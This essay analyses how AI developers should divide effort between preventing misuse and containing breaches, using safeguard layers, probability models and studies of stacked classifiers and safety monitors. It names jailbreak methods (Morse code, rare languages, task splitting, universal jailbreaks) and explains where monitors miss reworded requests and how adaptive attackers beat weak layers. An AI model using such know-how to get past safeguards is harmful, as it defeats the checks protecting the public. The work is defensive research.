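# How AI developers should divide effort between preventing misuse and containing breaches

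## What are the layers of protection, and what does effort on them cost?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, and let the public use them online. Most people want help with essays, code or spreadsheets, but a few want help causing serious harm, for example by writing a computer virus or growing a pathogen. Developers try to withhold that help with several safeguard layers. A safeguard layer is a measure that can stop, limit or reveal misuse, such as training the model to refuse or checking who opens an account.

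Work on these layers serves either prevention or containment. Prevention makes it less likely that someone seeking to misuse the model gets its help. Containment limits the harm once they have it. The developer notices the misuse, cuts off the user, repairs the safeguard that failed and warns those at risk. Most of this requires the model to run on the developer's own servers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy that the developer can't monitor, block or repair.

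For some years, little depended on how well the layers worked, because developers could argue that their models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. AI Lab Watch's newsletter article *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that a developer can show either that a system lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now say that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology, so they can no longer rely on the first argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, add that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the new models would help someone make a biological weapon.

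Using several layers of protection is usually called defence in depth. The term comes from the military, where a defender who holds several lines can lose the first and still stop the attack. Nuclear engineers adopted it for reactors, where it covers barriers against an accident, systems that contain radioactive material once an accident has begun, and emergency plans in case those systems fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls defence in depth "a core principle in risk management". It gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together provide a good deal of protection. The report's definition specifies independent layers. This matters because the chance of getting past all the layers is the product of the chances of getting past each one only if the layers fail independently.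 Defence in depth is a reason to have several layers, but it doesn't determine how much effort each should get.

### One attempt, from account to harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers in detail, using a worked example. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the example, the attacker has less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer is hypothetical and has a set of safeguards that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues expect leading companies to use.

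The novice begins by opening an account. The developer can check identities at this stage, which banks call "know your customer". The check is a form of prevention because it deters some people and keeps others out, but much of its value comes later, when it stops a banned user from opening another account. The same checks make trusted access possible, where vetted users, such as a laboratory that works on vaccines, get capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else.

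Next the novice sends a request, which goes to a safety classifier, a separate AI system that scores requests or answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. In the example, one classifier screens every incoming request, rejects the harmful ones at once and logs the incident. If the request passes, it reaches the model itself. Through refusal training, the developer has trained the model to decline such requests, often by building attacks against it and training it on those.

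A novice who meets a refusal will probably look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. People have put harmful requests into Morse code or into languages that were rare in the training data, and they have split harmful tasks into questions that look innocent individually. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that many leading models now resist most known jailbreaks, but new ones keep appearing. How useful a jailbreak is depends on how much it unlocks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful help. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy procedure that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer a model without safeguards would give. Someone whose project needs fifty answers may have to find fifty narrow jailbreaks,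 but would need to find only one universal jailbreak.

If the model complies, a second classifier checks the question and answer together and can still block the answer. This is the last layer of prevention. If it also fails, a breach has occurred, meaning the user gets help that the safeguards should have withheld.

A jailbreak is a technique, which may sit unused on a forum for months, while a breach is an event that happens to a particular developer at a particular time. A breach can happen without a jailbreak, when a model answers a plain request it should have refused or when a vetted user turns out to be dishonest. Breaches also come in degrees. Clymer and colleagues have the developer grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give).

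Developers also have reason to expect breaches. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues compiled developers' reports on prompt injection, which they describe as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. The success rate had been falling across major models released up to July 2025, but attackers given ten tries still got through about half the time. These results come from tests with attackers more skilled than the average novice and are weak evidence of how often real misuse succeeds, but they do make it hard to plan on prevention alone.

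If the developer does not notice that the answer got through, the result is a silent breach. Task splitting is hard to detect because no single message need look suspicious, and only a monitor that compares messages across conversations has much chance of catching the pattern. If the monitor raises a flag, the hypothetical developer suspends the account for a while, then warns the user, then bans them. In the worst cases, a staff member reads the logged incidents and reports the user to the authorities.

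Banning a user doesn't stop others from using the same jailbreak, so the developer also repairs the safeguard. In the example, the developer finds jailbreaks through its classifiers, on the internet, and through a bounty program that pays people to report them. It also buys them on black markets if the price drops to what a novice might pay. It adds all of them to the training data for the model and its classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. That pace is an assumption of the example, not a measurement of what companies manage. Clymer and colleagues allow a month to bring the overall risk back down after it starts to rise, a figure they call arbitrary.

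Finally, the answer may or may not lead to harm. The ban and the repair cannot take back the answer, but a novice who has an answer about a pathogen still needs to get materials and do the laboratory work correctly before they can cause an outbreak. Other people can intervene during these steps. Suppliers, for instance, can screen orders for reagents. How much containment can achieve depends heavily on how much time these steps leave, and for what kinds of harm.

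### Where prevention ends

Monitoring is a form of containment, even though it starts before anything has gone wrong, because it helps the developer detect breaches and attempted breaches and respond sooner. Reading account logs does not stop users from getting dangerous answers, except those deterred by the thought of a ban.

Engineers in other industries make the same distinction with a bowtie diagram, which Bengio and colleagues list in the 2026 report among the tools for analysing risk. The unwanted event is at the knot, with the routes to it on the left and its consequences on the right. If the event is a breach, identity checks, refusal training and blocking classifiers belong on the left, and monitoring, bans and repairs belong on the right. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, instead sorts the measures by what they act on. Access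 safeguards keep dangerous people away from the system, system safeguards keep people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working. Access and system safeguards belong on the left of the bowtie. Maintenance safeguards belong on both sides, because a developer may discover a weakness through a routine test or through a breach.

Preventing misuse and containing breaches rely on some of the same tools. The classifier that blocks a request also writes the log entry that the developer later uses to catch the user, and the repair that closes one breach prevents the next. A developer adding up its spending on prevention will therefore find some items that it could also count as containment. It is still useful to ask whether an extra engineer or chip would mostly help with prevention or containment.

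### What effort consists of

Some of the effort is people's working time. Developers need a red team to find and report ways past the safeguards, experts who know which requests would really help an attacker, engineers to retrain the classifiers, and reviewers to read what the monitors flag. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), developers test safeguards both singly and in combination. Testing a single layer shows where it is weak, while testing the whole system can reveal weaknesses that arise between parts that work correctly alone. Adding a layer therefore means testing it and retesting everything around it.

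Human review can require a large staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles a billion requests a day and its monitor flags one in 10,000. If each flag takes five minutes to check, reviewing all 100,000 takes more than 8,000 hours, or about a thousand people working full days. For this reason, developers leave most of the first reading to machines and reserve people for the worst cases.

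A classifier that reads every request uses computing power on each one, harmless or not, for as long as it runs, and the total grows with traffic. The chips it occupies could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. Refusal training, by contrast, uses most of its computing power before release and little afterwards.

Protections also burden people other than the developer. The largest such burden is probably false refusal, the blocking of a legitimate request. If a classifier on the same imaginary service wrongly stops one harmless request in a thousand, that makes about a million a day. Some of these errors are deliberate, because developers set a classifier to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. The errors also affect some users more than others. A question about the weak points of a country's defences against biological attack may come from a terrorist or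 from the official responsible for fixing them, and Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 report that enforcement against suspicious users can get in the way of useful safety research. Trusted access gives some of these people a way round the block, but it takes staff time for vetting and requires documents that applicants might rather not hand over.

It is mainly containment that reduces privacy, since developers find breaches by looking at what people do. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 update that overly broad monitoring could amount to surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary use. Better detection usually means keeping more records for longer, or reading more of them, and most of the people in those records have done nothing wrong. Identity checks, a preventive measure, raise a similar worry.

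Finally, more testing before release improves prevention but delays access for everyone, including the doctors and programmers who would have used the model well. The developer also risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, as the 2026 report observes, which gives it a reason to release early and count on catching problems afterwards. Releasing early is sometimes sensible, because real use exposes weaknesses that no test finds, but at other times the developer ends up containing problems it could have prevented with less effort.

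A single budget with a price for everything works tolerably well for chips and salaries, but much less well for expertise or users' privacy. A developer with spare computing power can run a larger classifier, which may make fewer mistakes, but it cannot turn that computing power into people who know virology. Nor does saving on salaries give users back their privacy. The burdens also fall on different people. The developer pays the staff, users put up with refusals, and the harm from a breach falls largely on people who never used the model. Bengio and colleagues treat this last point as a market failure, in which companies have too little reason to invest in safety because others bear the damage. A developer that counts only its own spending will probably spend too little on both prevention and containment, and may well favour whichever annoys its customers less.

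The developer has limited skilled staff and computing power, and its users have limited patience. How much of each should it use to make breaches rarer, and how much to find breaches and limit their effects, given that it will never notice some of them?

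## How should effort be divided if the layers fail independently?

The division of effort is easiest to work out when the layers fail independently, meaning that an attempt that gets past one classifier is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Real layers often share weaknesses, but the independent case gives a definite rule, which makes the effect of shared weaknesses easier to see.

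Each layer has a miss probability, the chance that it lets a misuse attempt through. An attempt becomes a breach only if every preventive layer misses it, so

Expected harm = attempts × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ × harm per breach

where m₁ to mₙ are the miss probabilities of the n preventive layers. Containment acts mainly on the last factor.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a developer faces 1,000 serious attempts a year. Account checks miss half of them, refusal training misses one in five of the rest, and a classifier on the answers misses one in ten of what remains. That leaves 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10 breaches, and if each does 100 units of harm, the expected total is 1,000 units a year. Halving any one of the five factors cuts the total to 500. The developer could do this by deterring half the attempts, improving the classifier until it misses one in twenty, or catching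 users early enough to halve the harm from each breach.

Equal improvements in percentage points, however, have unequal effects. Reducing the classifier's miss probability from 10% to 5% halves the harm, while reducing that of the account checks from 50% to 45% removes only a tenth of it. To judge a five-point improvement in a layer, a developer therefore needs to know what share of the attempts reaching that layer it missed before.

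The halving rule applies to the number of successful attempts, but less well to the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once, which may be all the attacker needs. In the test results that Bengio and colleagues compiled in 2025, attackers with ten tries got through about half the time. If the tries were independent, each had a roughly 6.7% chance of success. Halving that chance would lower the ten-try figure from 50% to 29%, but the fifty-try figure only from 97% to 82%. Against such attackers, the first few halvings of the chance that an attempt gets through achieve little, and later ones achieve more. Halving the harm that a successful attacker can do still halves the total harm, which is a reason to favour containment where attackers are persistent and the preventive layers let some attempts through.

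### The case for funding every layer

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the same multiplication to a much larger danger. They divide the course of a catastrophe into three stages. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen, response makes it less likely to grow to a global scale, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone. The chance of extinction is c × g × e, where c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience.

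This multiplication is correct even if the layers share weaknesses, because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures. If the layers fail independently, a planner can also improve one factor without changing the others.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which of the three factors a given sum of money could halve most often. They expect a factor close to 100% to be a poor choice, because cutting it to 50% may be much harder than halving a smaller one. Their example is a large asteroid. People might deflect it, and they might store or produce enough food to survive the aftermath, but once it has hit, there is probably little anyone can do to keep the catastrophe from becoming global. Money spent on response would be wasted, so it should go to prevention and resilience. Money spent on containment would likewise be wasted when an attacker gets everything they need before anyone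 could notice.

They argue for spending a good deal on all three layers when each has a decent chance of stopping the danger. Once the easy improvements in one layer run out, another layer offers as much for the same money. Their argument requires a fairly large total budget, because a small one may run out before the easy improvements do, and then it should all go to one layer. They leave out interactions between layers and do not specify how quickly each layer's probability of failure falls as spending rises, although the best division depends on it.

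One objection to treating equal relative gains as equally valuable is that the early layers also stop smaller harms. Society uses preventive measures against incidents of every size but relies on the last layers only in the worst cases. Halving the chance that an early layer fails therefore does more good than halving the chance that a late one does.

The objection is correct. Suppose each of the ten breaches does 20 units of harm directly and has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster that does 8,000 more. The expected total is 10 × (20 + 80) = 1,000 units. Halving the number of breaches reduces it to 500, but halving the chance of disaster reduces it only to 600, because the direct harm remains. Halving the late layer's failure rate therefore prevents less harm than halving the number of breaches, and the shortfall equals the share of expected harm that is direct, here a fifth. This difference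 may be negligible for pathogens, where rare disasters probably account for nearly all the expected harm, but it could be large for fraud or routine hacking.

This is a reason to favour early layers over late ones, but some containment comes early. Banning a fraudster after the third victim reduces everyday harm, just as a better classifier would. The objection also doesn't undermine Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument on its own terms, since they were trying to minimise only the chance of extinction. They say that a complete answer would have to consider more than extinction risks.

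### Making a loss rarer or making it smaller

Economists have studied a closely related choice since at least 1972, when *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) called effort that makes a loss less likely "self-protection" and effort that makes it smaller "self-insurance". These correspond roughly to prevention and containment. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) sets out the standard model of self-protection, in which a person faces one possible loss and its probability falls as the person spends more on protection. The person bears this cost whether or not the loss occurs, much as a developer pays for a classifier even in a year without attacks.

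Ehrlich and Becker mainly studied how these efforts combine with market insurance. Ceci and Cretarola (2025), in *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach*, summarise the two main conclusions. When insurance becomes more expensive, people do more to limit the size of a loss, but they may do less to lower its probability. Neither result settles the developer's problem, because insurance would compensate the developer, while most of the harm from a serious breach falls on other people.

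*Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) models the problem without insurance. Someone faces a loss of size l with probability p, and can pay to reduce either. In a company's computer security, for example, firewalls and staff training reduce p, while backups and incident response reduce l. They aim to minimise the cost of these efforts plus a measure of the remaining risk. In the least cautious version, this measure is the expected loss, p × l.

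With this measure, reducing the size of the loss by one unit saves p units on average, so the reduction is worth less when the loss is less likely. In the earlier example, a monitoring system that cuts the harm per breach by a fifth saves 200 units a year when there are ten breaches, but only 100 when a better classifier has reduced them to five. If the system costs the equivalent of 150 units a year to run, it is worth having only in the first case. Good containment likewise makes further prevention less valuable. A developer with an open budget, who spends on anything that avoids more harm than it costs, should therefore usually spend less on containment as prevention improves.

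Chong identifies an exception, which is that prevention and containment may be cheaper together than apart because they share information and set-up costs. If the saving is large enough, doing more of one justifies doing more of the other. AI safeguards plausibly offer some of these savings, since the logs from a blocking classifier are also used for monitoring. But prevention and containment can also compete for the same engineers, which makes each more expensive as the other grows and strengthens the tendency to substitute one for the other. Caution also strengthens this tendency, because if the planner looks at the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, the p × l term counts twenty times as much (as long as p is below 5%), and the shared savings would have to be correspondingly larger to outweigh it.

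With a fixed budget, however, success at prevention is not in itself a reason to move money away from containment. Halving the breaches halves what the monitoring would save, but it also halves what a further improvement in prevention would save, so the relative value of the two stays the same. If the easy improvements in prevention were now used up, that would be a reason to move money towards containment.

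The answer changes again if the planner cares only about meeting a threshold, as when a company promises to keep the yearly chance of a large-scale attack below 1%. Chong examines one such measure, Value-at-Risk, which banks use to state the loss they expect not to exceed at a given level of confidence. At 99% confidence, it counts a possible loss as zero if its probability is 1% or less, and in full otherwise. Chong proves that under this measure the cheapest policy never needs to combine prevention and containment. The planner does nothing, uses just enough prevention to reach the threshold, or relies on containment alone. If prevention cannot reach the threshold, it does not reduce the measured loss.

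That conclusion comes from measuring success against a target probability of catastrophe. A 0.9% chance of catastrophe is hardly less worrying than a 1.1% chance, and a developer that judged itself only by such a target would have no reason to put effort into containment after meeting it.

Chong models a single possible loss, but a developer faces repeated losses, which Ceci and Cretarola model. In their model, one kind of effort reduces the rate of losses by some proportion, the other reduces the size of each loss in the same way, and the planner can adjust both over time. The average loss is still the product of rate and size, so halving either halves it. But their planner is averse to risk, and so also cares how much the total varies. Halving the number of breaches in the running example leaves about five a year at 100 units each, and halving their size leaves about ten at 50. Both average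 500 units a year, but the total varies less from year to year when the losses are many and small. A planner who particularly fears a very bad year thus has some reason to prefer containment when the proportional gains are equal.

### When to concentrate and when to spread

With a fixed budget, the developer should compare the percentage by which one more unit of effort would cut each layer's factor in the expected harm. Suppose one more engineer would cut the miss probability by 10% if assigned to the classifier, or the harm per breach by 4% if assigned to containment. Moving an engineer from containment to the classifier then multiplies the expected harm by about 0.90/0.96, or 0.94. The developer should keep moving people until the percentages are equal across all the layers that receive any effort. A layer should receive none if its first unit of effort would achieve a smaller percentage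 cut than that.

This rule does not depend on the starting miss probabilities. Nor does it depend on the number of attempts or the initial harm per breach, which affect only how large the budget should be. Even a layer that lets through half of all attempts should get extra effort only if effort improves it faster, which may well be the case when nobody has worked on it much.

If each unit of effort always cuts a layer's miss probability by the same percentage, then under the rule all the effort should go to the layer with the largest percentage cut. Suppose one unit cuts the first layer's miss probability by 20% and the second layer's by 10%. Nine units on the first layer leave 0.8⁹, or 13.4%, of the risk. Moving one of them to the second layer leaves 15.1%, and each further move leaves more. If two layers tie for the largest cut, any split between them works equally well.

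Concentrating effort is best here even though returns diminish in the usual sense. Economists often assume, as Peter notes, that each extra unit of self-protection lowers the probability of a loss by less than the one before. That holds here because each unit of effort cuts the miss probability by a fifth. A probability of 50% falls to 40%, then 32%, then 25.6%, so the gains shrink from ten percentage points to eight to 6.4. Spreading effort is best only if the fraction removed by each unit shrinks too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument for funding every layer needs this stronger assumption.

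A second invented example, with three layers, has returns that fall in this way. Putting x units of effort into layer i multiplies its factor by (1 + x)^(−a), where a is 2 for the first layer and 1 for the other two. The first unit on layer two or three halves its factor, the second reduces it from a half to a third of its original value, and the third from a third to a quarter. Layer one's factor falls faster, to a quarter after one unit and a ninth after two, but its returns also diminish.

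The developer has nine units of effort to divide. A little more effort on a layer reduces risk at a proportional rate of a/(1 + x). Risk is lowest when this rate is equal across the layers, so 1 + x must be twice as large for layer one as for each of the others. The three values of 1 + x add up to 12, the nine units plus one for each layer, so they must be 6, 3 and 3. The best split is therefore 5, 2 and 2, which leaves 1/6² × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/324 of the original risk.

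| Units on layers one, two and three | Risk remaining | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2 | 1/324 | 0.31% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1/256 | 0.39% |
| 7, 1, 1 | 1/256 | 0.39% |
| 9, 0, 0 | 1/100 | 1.00% |
| 0, 9, 0 | 1/10 | 10.00% |

Putting all effort into the best layer leaves more than three times as much risk as the best split. An equal split, which doesn't require knowing which layer is best, leaves only about 27% more risk than the best split. With these returns, a developer unsure of its estimates adds fairly little risk by spreading its effort, but could add a great deal by concentrating on the wrong layer. An equal split does much worse under constant percentage returns, so the comparison depends on the assumed curve, which was not based on measurements of real safeguards.

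In this example, the best split also depends on the size of the budget. At the start, a little effort on layer one achieves twice the proportional reduction that it would on either other layer. This advantage lasts until layer one has received one unit, so a developer with one unit or less should put it all there. Beyond that point, half of each additional unit should go to layer one and a quarter to each of the others, so a budget of nine units is split 5, 2 and 2.

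Past spending counts in the same way. If the developer had already put five units into layer one and none into the others, the next four should all go to layers two and three, even though layer one is the most responsive. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' paper complains that people working on extinction risk have neglected response and resilience relative to prevention. The commenter gives no figures and is not discussing AI developers, but if a developer had similarly neglected containment, the next unit of effort might do the most good there.

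Some layers may achieve almost nothing until they reach a workable size, as when a monitoring team is too small to read its own alerts. Returns on effort then rise at first, so a small budget is better spent on getting one layer to work properly than on starting three. The rule about equal percentages can mislead here because it compares small changes, when a large change is needed to make the layer useful.

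Analysts and chips are not interchangeable, so a developer needs to compare the layers separately for each. If another analyst would do the most good in monitoring and spare chips would do the most good in a larger classifier, the developer should improve both layers, even if constant returns mean that each resource should go entirely to one layer.

### Three modest improvements or one excellent detector

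Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) conclude in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* that organisations gain more from moderately improving several layers than from concentrating their investment in one highly optimised detector. They model a computer system with three detectors, which watch the network, the devices on it and the industrial control equipment. The system catches an attack if any of them flags it. Adding AI to a detector recovers a fraction α of the attacks it would otherwise have missed, so its miss probability is multiplied by 1 − α. A moderate improvement corresponds to an α of around 0.3.

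The model does not show how to divide effort among layers that fail independently. Improving three detectors by α = 0.3 each leaves 0.7³, or 34.3%, of the original misses, and improving one detector by α ≈ 0.66 leaves about the same share. The better plan is the one that takes less effort, but the model does not include the effort each improvement requires. The simulations do not compare the plans either, because every run applies the same α to all the layers present.

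If each unit of effort removes the same percentage of a detector's remaining misses, the two plans take the same effort. Spreading effort across the detectors is better if that percentage falls as a detector improves. This is plausible, because the last few misses are often the hardest to catch, but it is an extra assumption. The case for spreading also depends on the three detectors being about equally easy to improve and on the fixed cost of adding AI to each one being small. An organisation that would have to buy and maintain three separate systems might do better with one.

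The simulation results support spreading effort across layers less than they appear to. With α at 0.3, AI raises the detection rate from 61.6% to 73.2% for a system with one layer, from 89.4% to 94.8% with two, and from 95.2% to 98.4% with three. Aljumaily and colleagues take this to mean that AI contributes most where additional layers have begun to add little. However, the gain in percentage points shrinks from 11.5 to 5.4 to just over three. The share of misses that AI removes does grow, from 30% to 51% to 66%, but the three-layer system has received three improvements, which is three times the effort given to the one-layer system.

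Their model accounts for false alarms, which the formula for expected harm leaves out. Each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless activity, and since any one of them can raise the alarm, the three together flag 14.3%. If a chatbot's safeguards blocked requests this way, they would refuse about one harmless request in seven. Adding blocking layers increases false alarms, but improving existing layers need not, and in the model it doesn't, because each detector's false-alarm rate stays fixed. A developer therefore has to weigh the extra protection from another blocking layer against the frustration its false refusals cause users. A layer that only records suspicious activity avoids those refusals.

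Human review can reduce false alarms, but in this model it also dismisses some real attacks. The reviewer recognises 90% of genuine attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless alerts. As the share of alerts under review rises from 12% to 100%, the chance that a harmless event leads to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, while the detection rate falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection falls because a reviewer can dismiss attacks that the detectors caught, whereas an additional detector could catch attacks that the others missed. These results assume that the system acts correctly on every alert nobody reviews. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that more review becomes worthwhile if automatic action sometimes fails.

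The model has been run only on simulated detectors, with parameters chosen for illustration, and its assumption of independence is a stated limitation. An attacker who has beaten the network detector may also have a better chance of beating the one on the device. If so, improving all three detectors could leave well over 34.3% of the misses.

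## When is one strong layer better than several weaker ones?

If three layers each miss 10% of misuse attempts and fail independently, only 0.1% of attempts get past all three. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's misses have the same cause, such as a dangerous subject that nobody thought to include in the training data. That cause lets 1% of attempts past all three layers. Each layer also misses another 9% of attempts independently, so all three miss a further 0.09³, or 0.07%. In total, about 1.1% of attempts succeed, roughly eleven times as many as if all failures were independent, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of those successful attempts.

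Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several layers fail for one shared reason, as they do here. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the share of attempts that get through from 1.07% to 1.01%, and no number of such layers could bring it below 1%. A single layer that missed 1% of attempts would do slightly better than the three weaker ones. If the three failed independently, however, the single layer would let through ten times as many attempts as they would together.

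Whether a single layer is better depends on how much the same effort would improve it. The table compares three invented cases. In the last, a layer's miss rate is 1/(1 + x) after x units of effort, so nine units reduce it to 10%, and putting all 27 units into one layer reduces it to 1/28, or 3.6%.

| Returns on effort | Misses of one layer that gets all the effort | Share of misses with a common cause above which one layer is better |
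|---|---|---|
| Each unit cuts misses by the same percentage | 0.1% | 0% |
| Later units cut misses by somewhat less | 1% | about 9% |
| Misses fall as 1/(1 + x) | 3.6% | about 35% |

If each extra unit of effort cuts a layer's failure rate by the same percentage, one strong layer is better than several weaker ones that share any cause of failure. If returns diminish quickly, several layers are still better even when they share a third of their failures.

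The comparison assumes that the extra effort on the single layer also deals with the common cause. If a subject is missing from the training data, a larger classifier trained on the same data will still miss that 1%, so it can't do noticeably better than the three layers. It may be best to work on the cause directly. In the three-layer example, halving the common cause reduces what gets through from 1.07% to 0.57%, while halving one layer's own misses reduces it only to 1.04%. Adding the missing subject is therefore the better use of effort even if it takes ten times as much work.

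### What layers have in common

Layers often share a base model, because a developer can build a classifier cheaply from a model it already has. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) warns that an input that fools a model will also fool an AI judge from the same model family that assesses its answers. It adds that layers can fail on the same language. If the classifier on requests can't read Telugu written in Latin letters, the one on answers can't either, so miss rates measured in English understate the risk in India.

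Shared training data has a similar effect. If a developer trains the model and its classifiers on the same collection of jailbreaks, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, none of the layers will have been trained on a jailbreak that the collection lacks. Staff can also be a common cause of failure. If the same few virologists decide which requests count as dangerous, refusal training, classifiers and human reviewers will all overlook whatever the virologists overlooked.

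Layers that have nothing in common can also fail together, because some attempts are harder to stop than others. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from a skilled attacker. Each layer misses 55% of those attempts and 5% of the rest, which is 10% overall, and the layers fail independently against any one attacker. Three layers would then let through 1.7% of attempts, nearly all from skilled attackers, rather than the 0.1% expected from multiplying the overall miss rates. Using a different base model for each layer would not change this, so the developer would need a layer that does better against skilled attackers.

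For two layers with miss probabilities p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

Chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is zero if they are independent. If each layer misses 10%, the formula gives a combined miss rate of 1% when ρ is 0 and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. Even when ρ is 0.5, the second layer is worth having because it nearly halves what gets through, but a developer that assumed independence would expect less than a fifth of the breaches it actually gets.

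Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how much real safeguards overlap. They tested seven safeguards separately on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, attacking each with 100 harmful requests. Two runs against the model with no safeguards succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. For pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard, 71% of the correlation disappeared once they accounted for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model. The overlap therefore seems to have come mainly from differences in how difficult the requests were, as in the example of the skilled attackers. On a second model, which refuses more readily, difficulty explained only 34% of the correlation, so the 71% figure may not hold for the models that companies now deploy.

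Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, analyse how alignment techniques, which aim to keep an AI system from causing harm of its own accord, can fail together. They point out that ten techniques with a 10% chance of failure each would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten cases if they were perfectly correlated. Misuse is a different problem, but the same reasoning applies to layers of protection against it.

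To judge which of these extremes is closer to reality, Dung and Mai examine whether seven techniques would still work under seven adverse conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Three techniques that are easy to adopt would fail under nearly all the same conditions, because they all add a round of feedback to the same standard training process. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses would either reduce performance much more or require much more human labour. A developer guarding against misuse would probably face a similar trade-off if it wanted independent layers, since it would have to pay for a second base model, a second set of training data or a second team.

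Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table lists the conditions that could defeat each technique but doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are, so two techniques that share a weakness may still rarely fail together. They still conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others to one that fails less often. For example, suppose the existing layer misses 10% of attempts. If a new layer misses 5% of attempts, all of which the first layer also misses, then 5% get past both layers. If the new layer instead misses 20%, but independently of the first, only 2% get past both.

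### What happened when researchers stacked safeguards

A monitor adds nothing when it catches a request that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested how well monitors catch the harmful requests that a model answers. The study used 647 requests, the open model Gemma-4-31B and seven monitors, four of which read the text of the request and three the model's internal activity. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. All seven caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered, and for one monitor the share was more than six times as large. This happened because the model and the monitors both relied on how openly a request stated its purpose.

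Karne then looked at 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. The best monitor missed 153 of them. The best pair missed 108, but it also flagged 1.8% of ordinary conversations. When Karne allowed the best monitor nearly as many false alarms, it missed 116 on its own. When pairs had to stay within the original 1%, none that flagged a request if either monitor did was better than the best single monitor. All seven monitors together missed 184. Combining monitors hurt because each one had to be made less sensitive to keep total false alarms down.

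Retraining one monitor to give less weight to wording helped far more, raising its detection rate on requests that the model answered from 24% to 89%. This is fairly direct evidence for one strong layer over several weaker ones, at least where the layers share a weakness and users will put up with only so many false refusals. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the rewording of Karne's requests wasn't aimed at beating a particular monitor.

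Alotaibi and Ahmed tested attackers who knew the defences, and they also ran their seven safeguards together. One of the seven was a guard model, a safety classifier that reads both requests and answers. On its own it let through 3% of the harmful requests. All seven together let through 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the full set left many more harmless requests unanswered. Of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, the unprotected model failed to answer 8. That number rose to 26 with the guard model and 83 with all seven safeguards.

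Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57%, against 65% for the best of them alone. A calculation from their individual results had predicted 47%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone. But most of these safeguards blocked almost nothing when attacked, so the experiment compared one strong layer with several very weak ones. Moderately strong layers might have done better.

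The guard model was also weaker against a second kind of attack, letting through 19% of the requests instead of 3%, even though that attack used only a thirtieth as much computation. A developer that has tested its best layer against only one kind of attack may therefore be much less safe than it thinks, which is a reason to keep some protection that works differently.

### Attackers who adapt

Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that layered safeguards have proved vulnerable to sophisticated attacks designed to break each layer. A layer's miss probability describes how often it fails against some mix of attempts, but an attacker who can learn will change that mix and choose where to strike. Bier and Abhichandani (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, argue that protection against an intelligent adversary is therefore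 a problem in game theory, in which the defender looks for the best defence against the best attack.

Adaptation matters most when it makes a whole class of layers useless at once. Suppose a novice gets past each of five weak layers 50% of the time and past one strong layer 10% of the time. The weak layers together are better against the novice, who gets past all five only 3% of the time. But suppose an expert gets past each weak layer 95% of the time and the strong one 20% of the time. The expert gets past all five weak layers 77% of the time, nearly four times as often as the strong one. Even with ten weak layers, the expert would get through 60% of the time. Against sufficiently skilled attackers, then, a developer should put its effort into one layer that they can't easily defeat.

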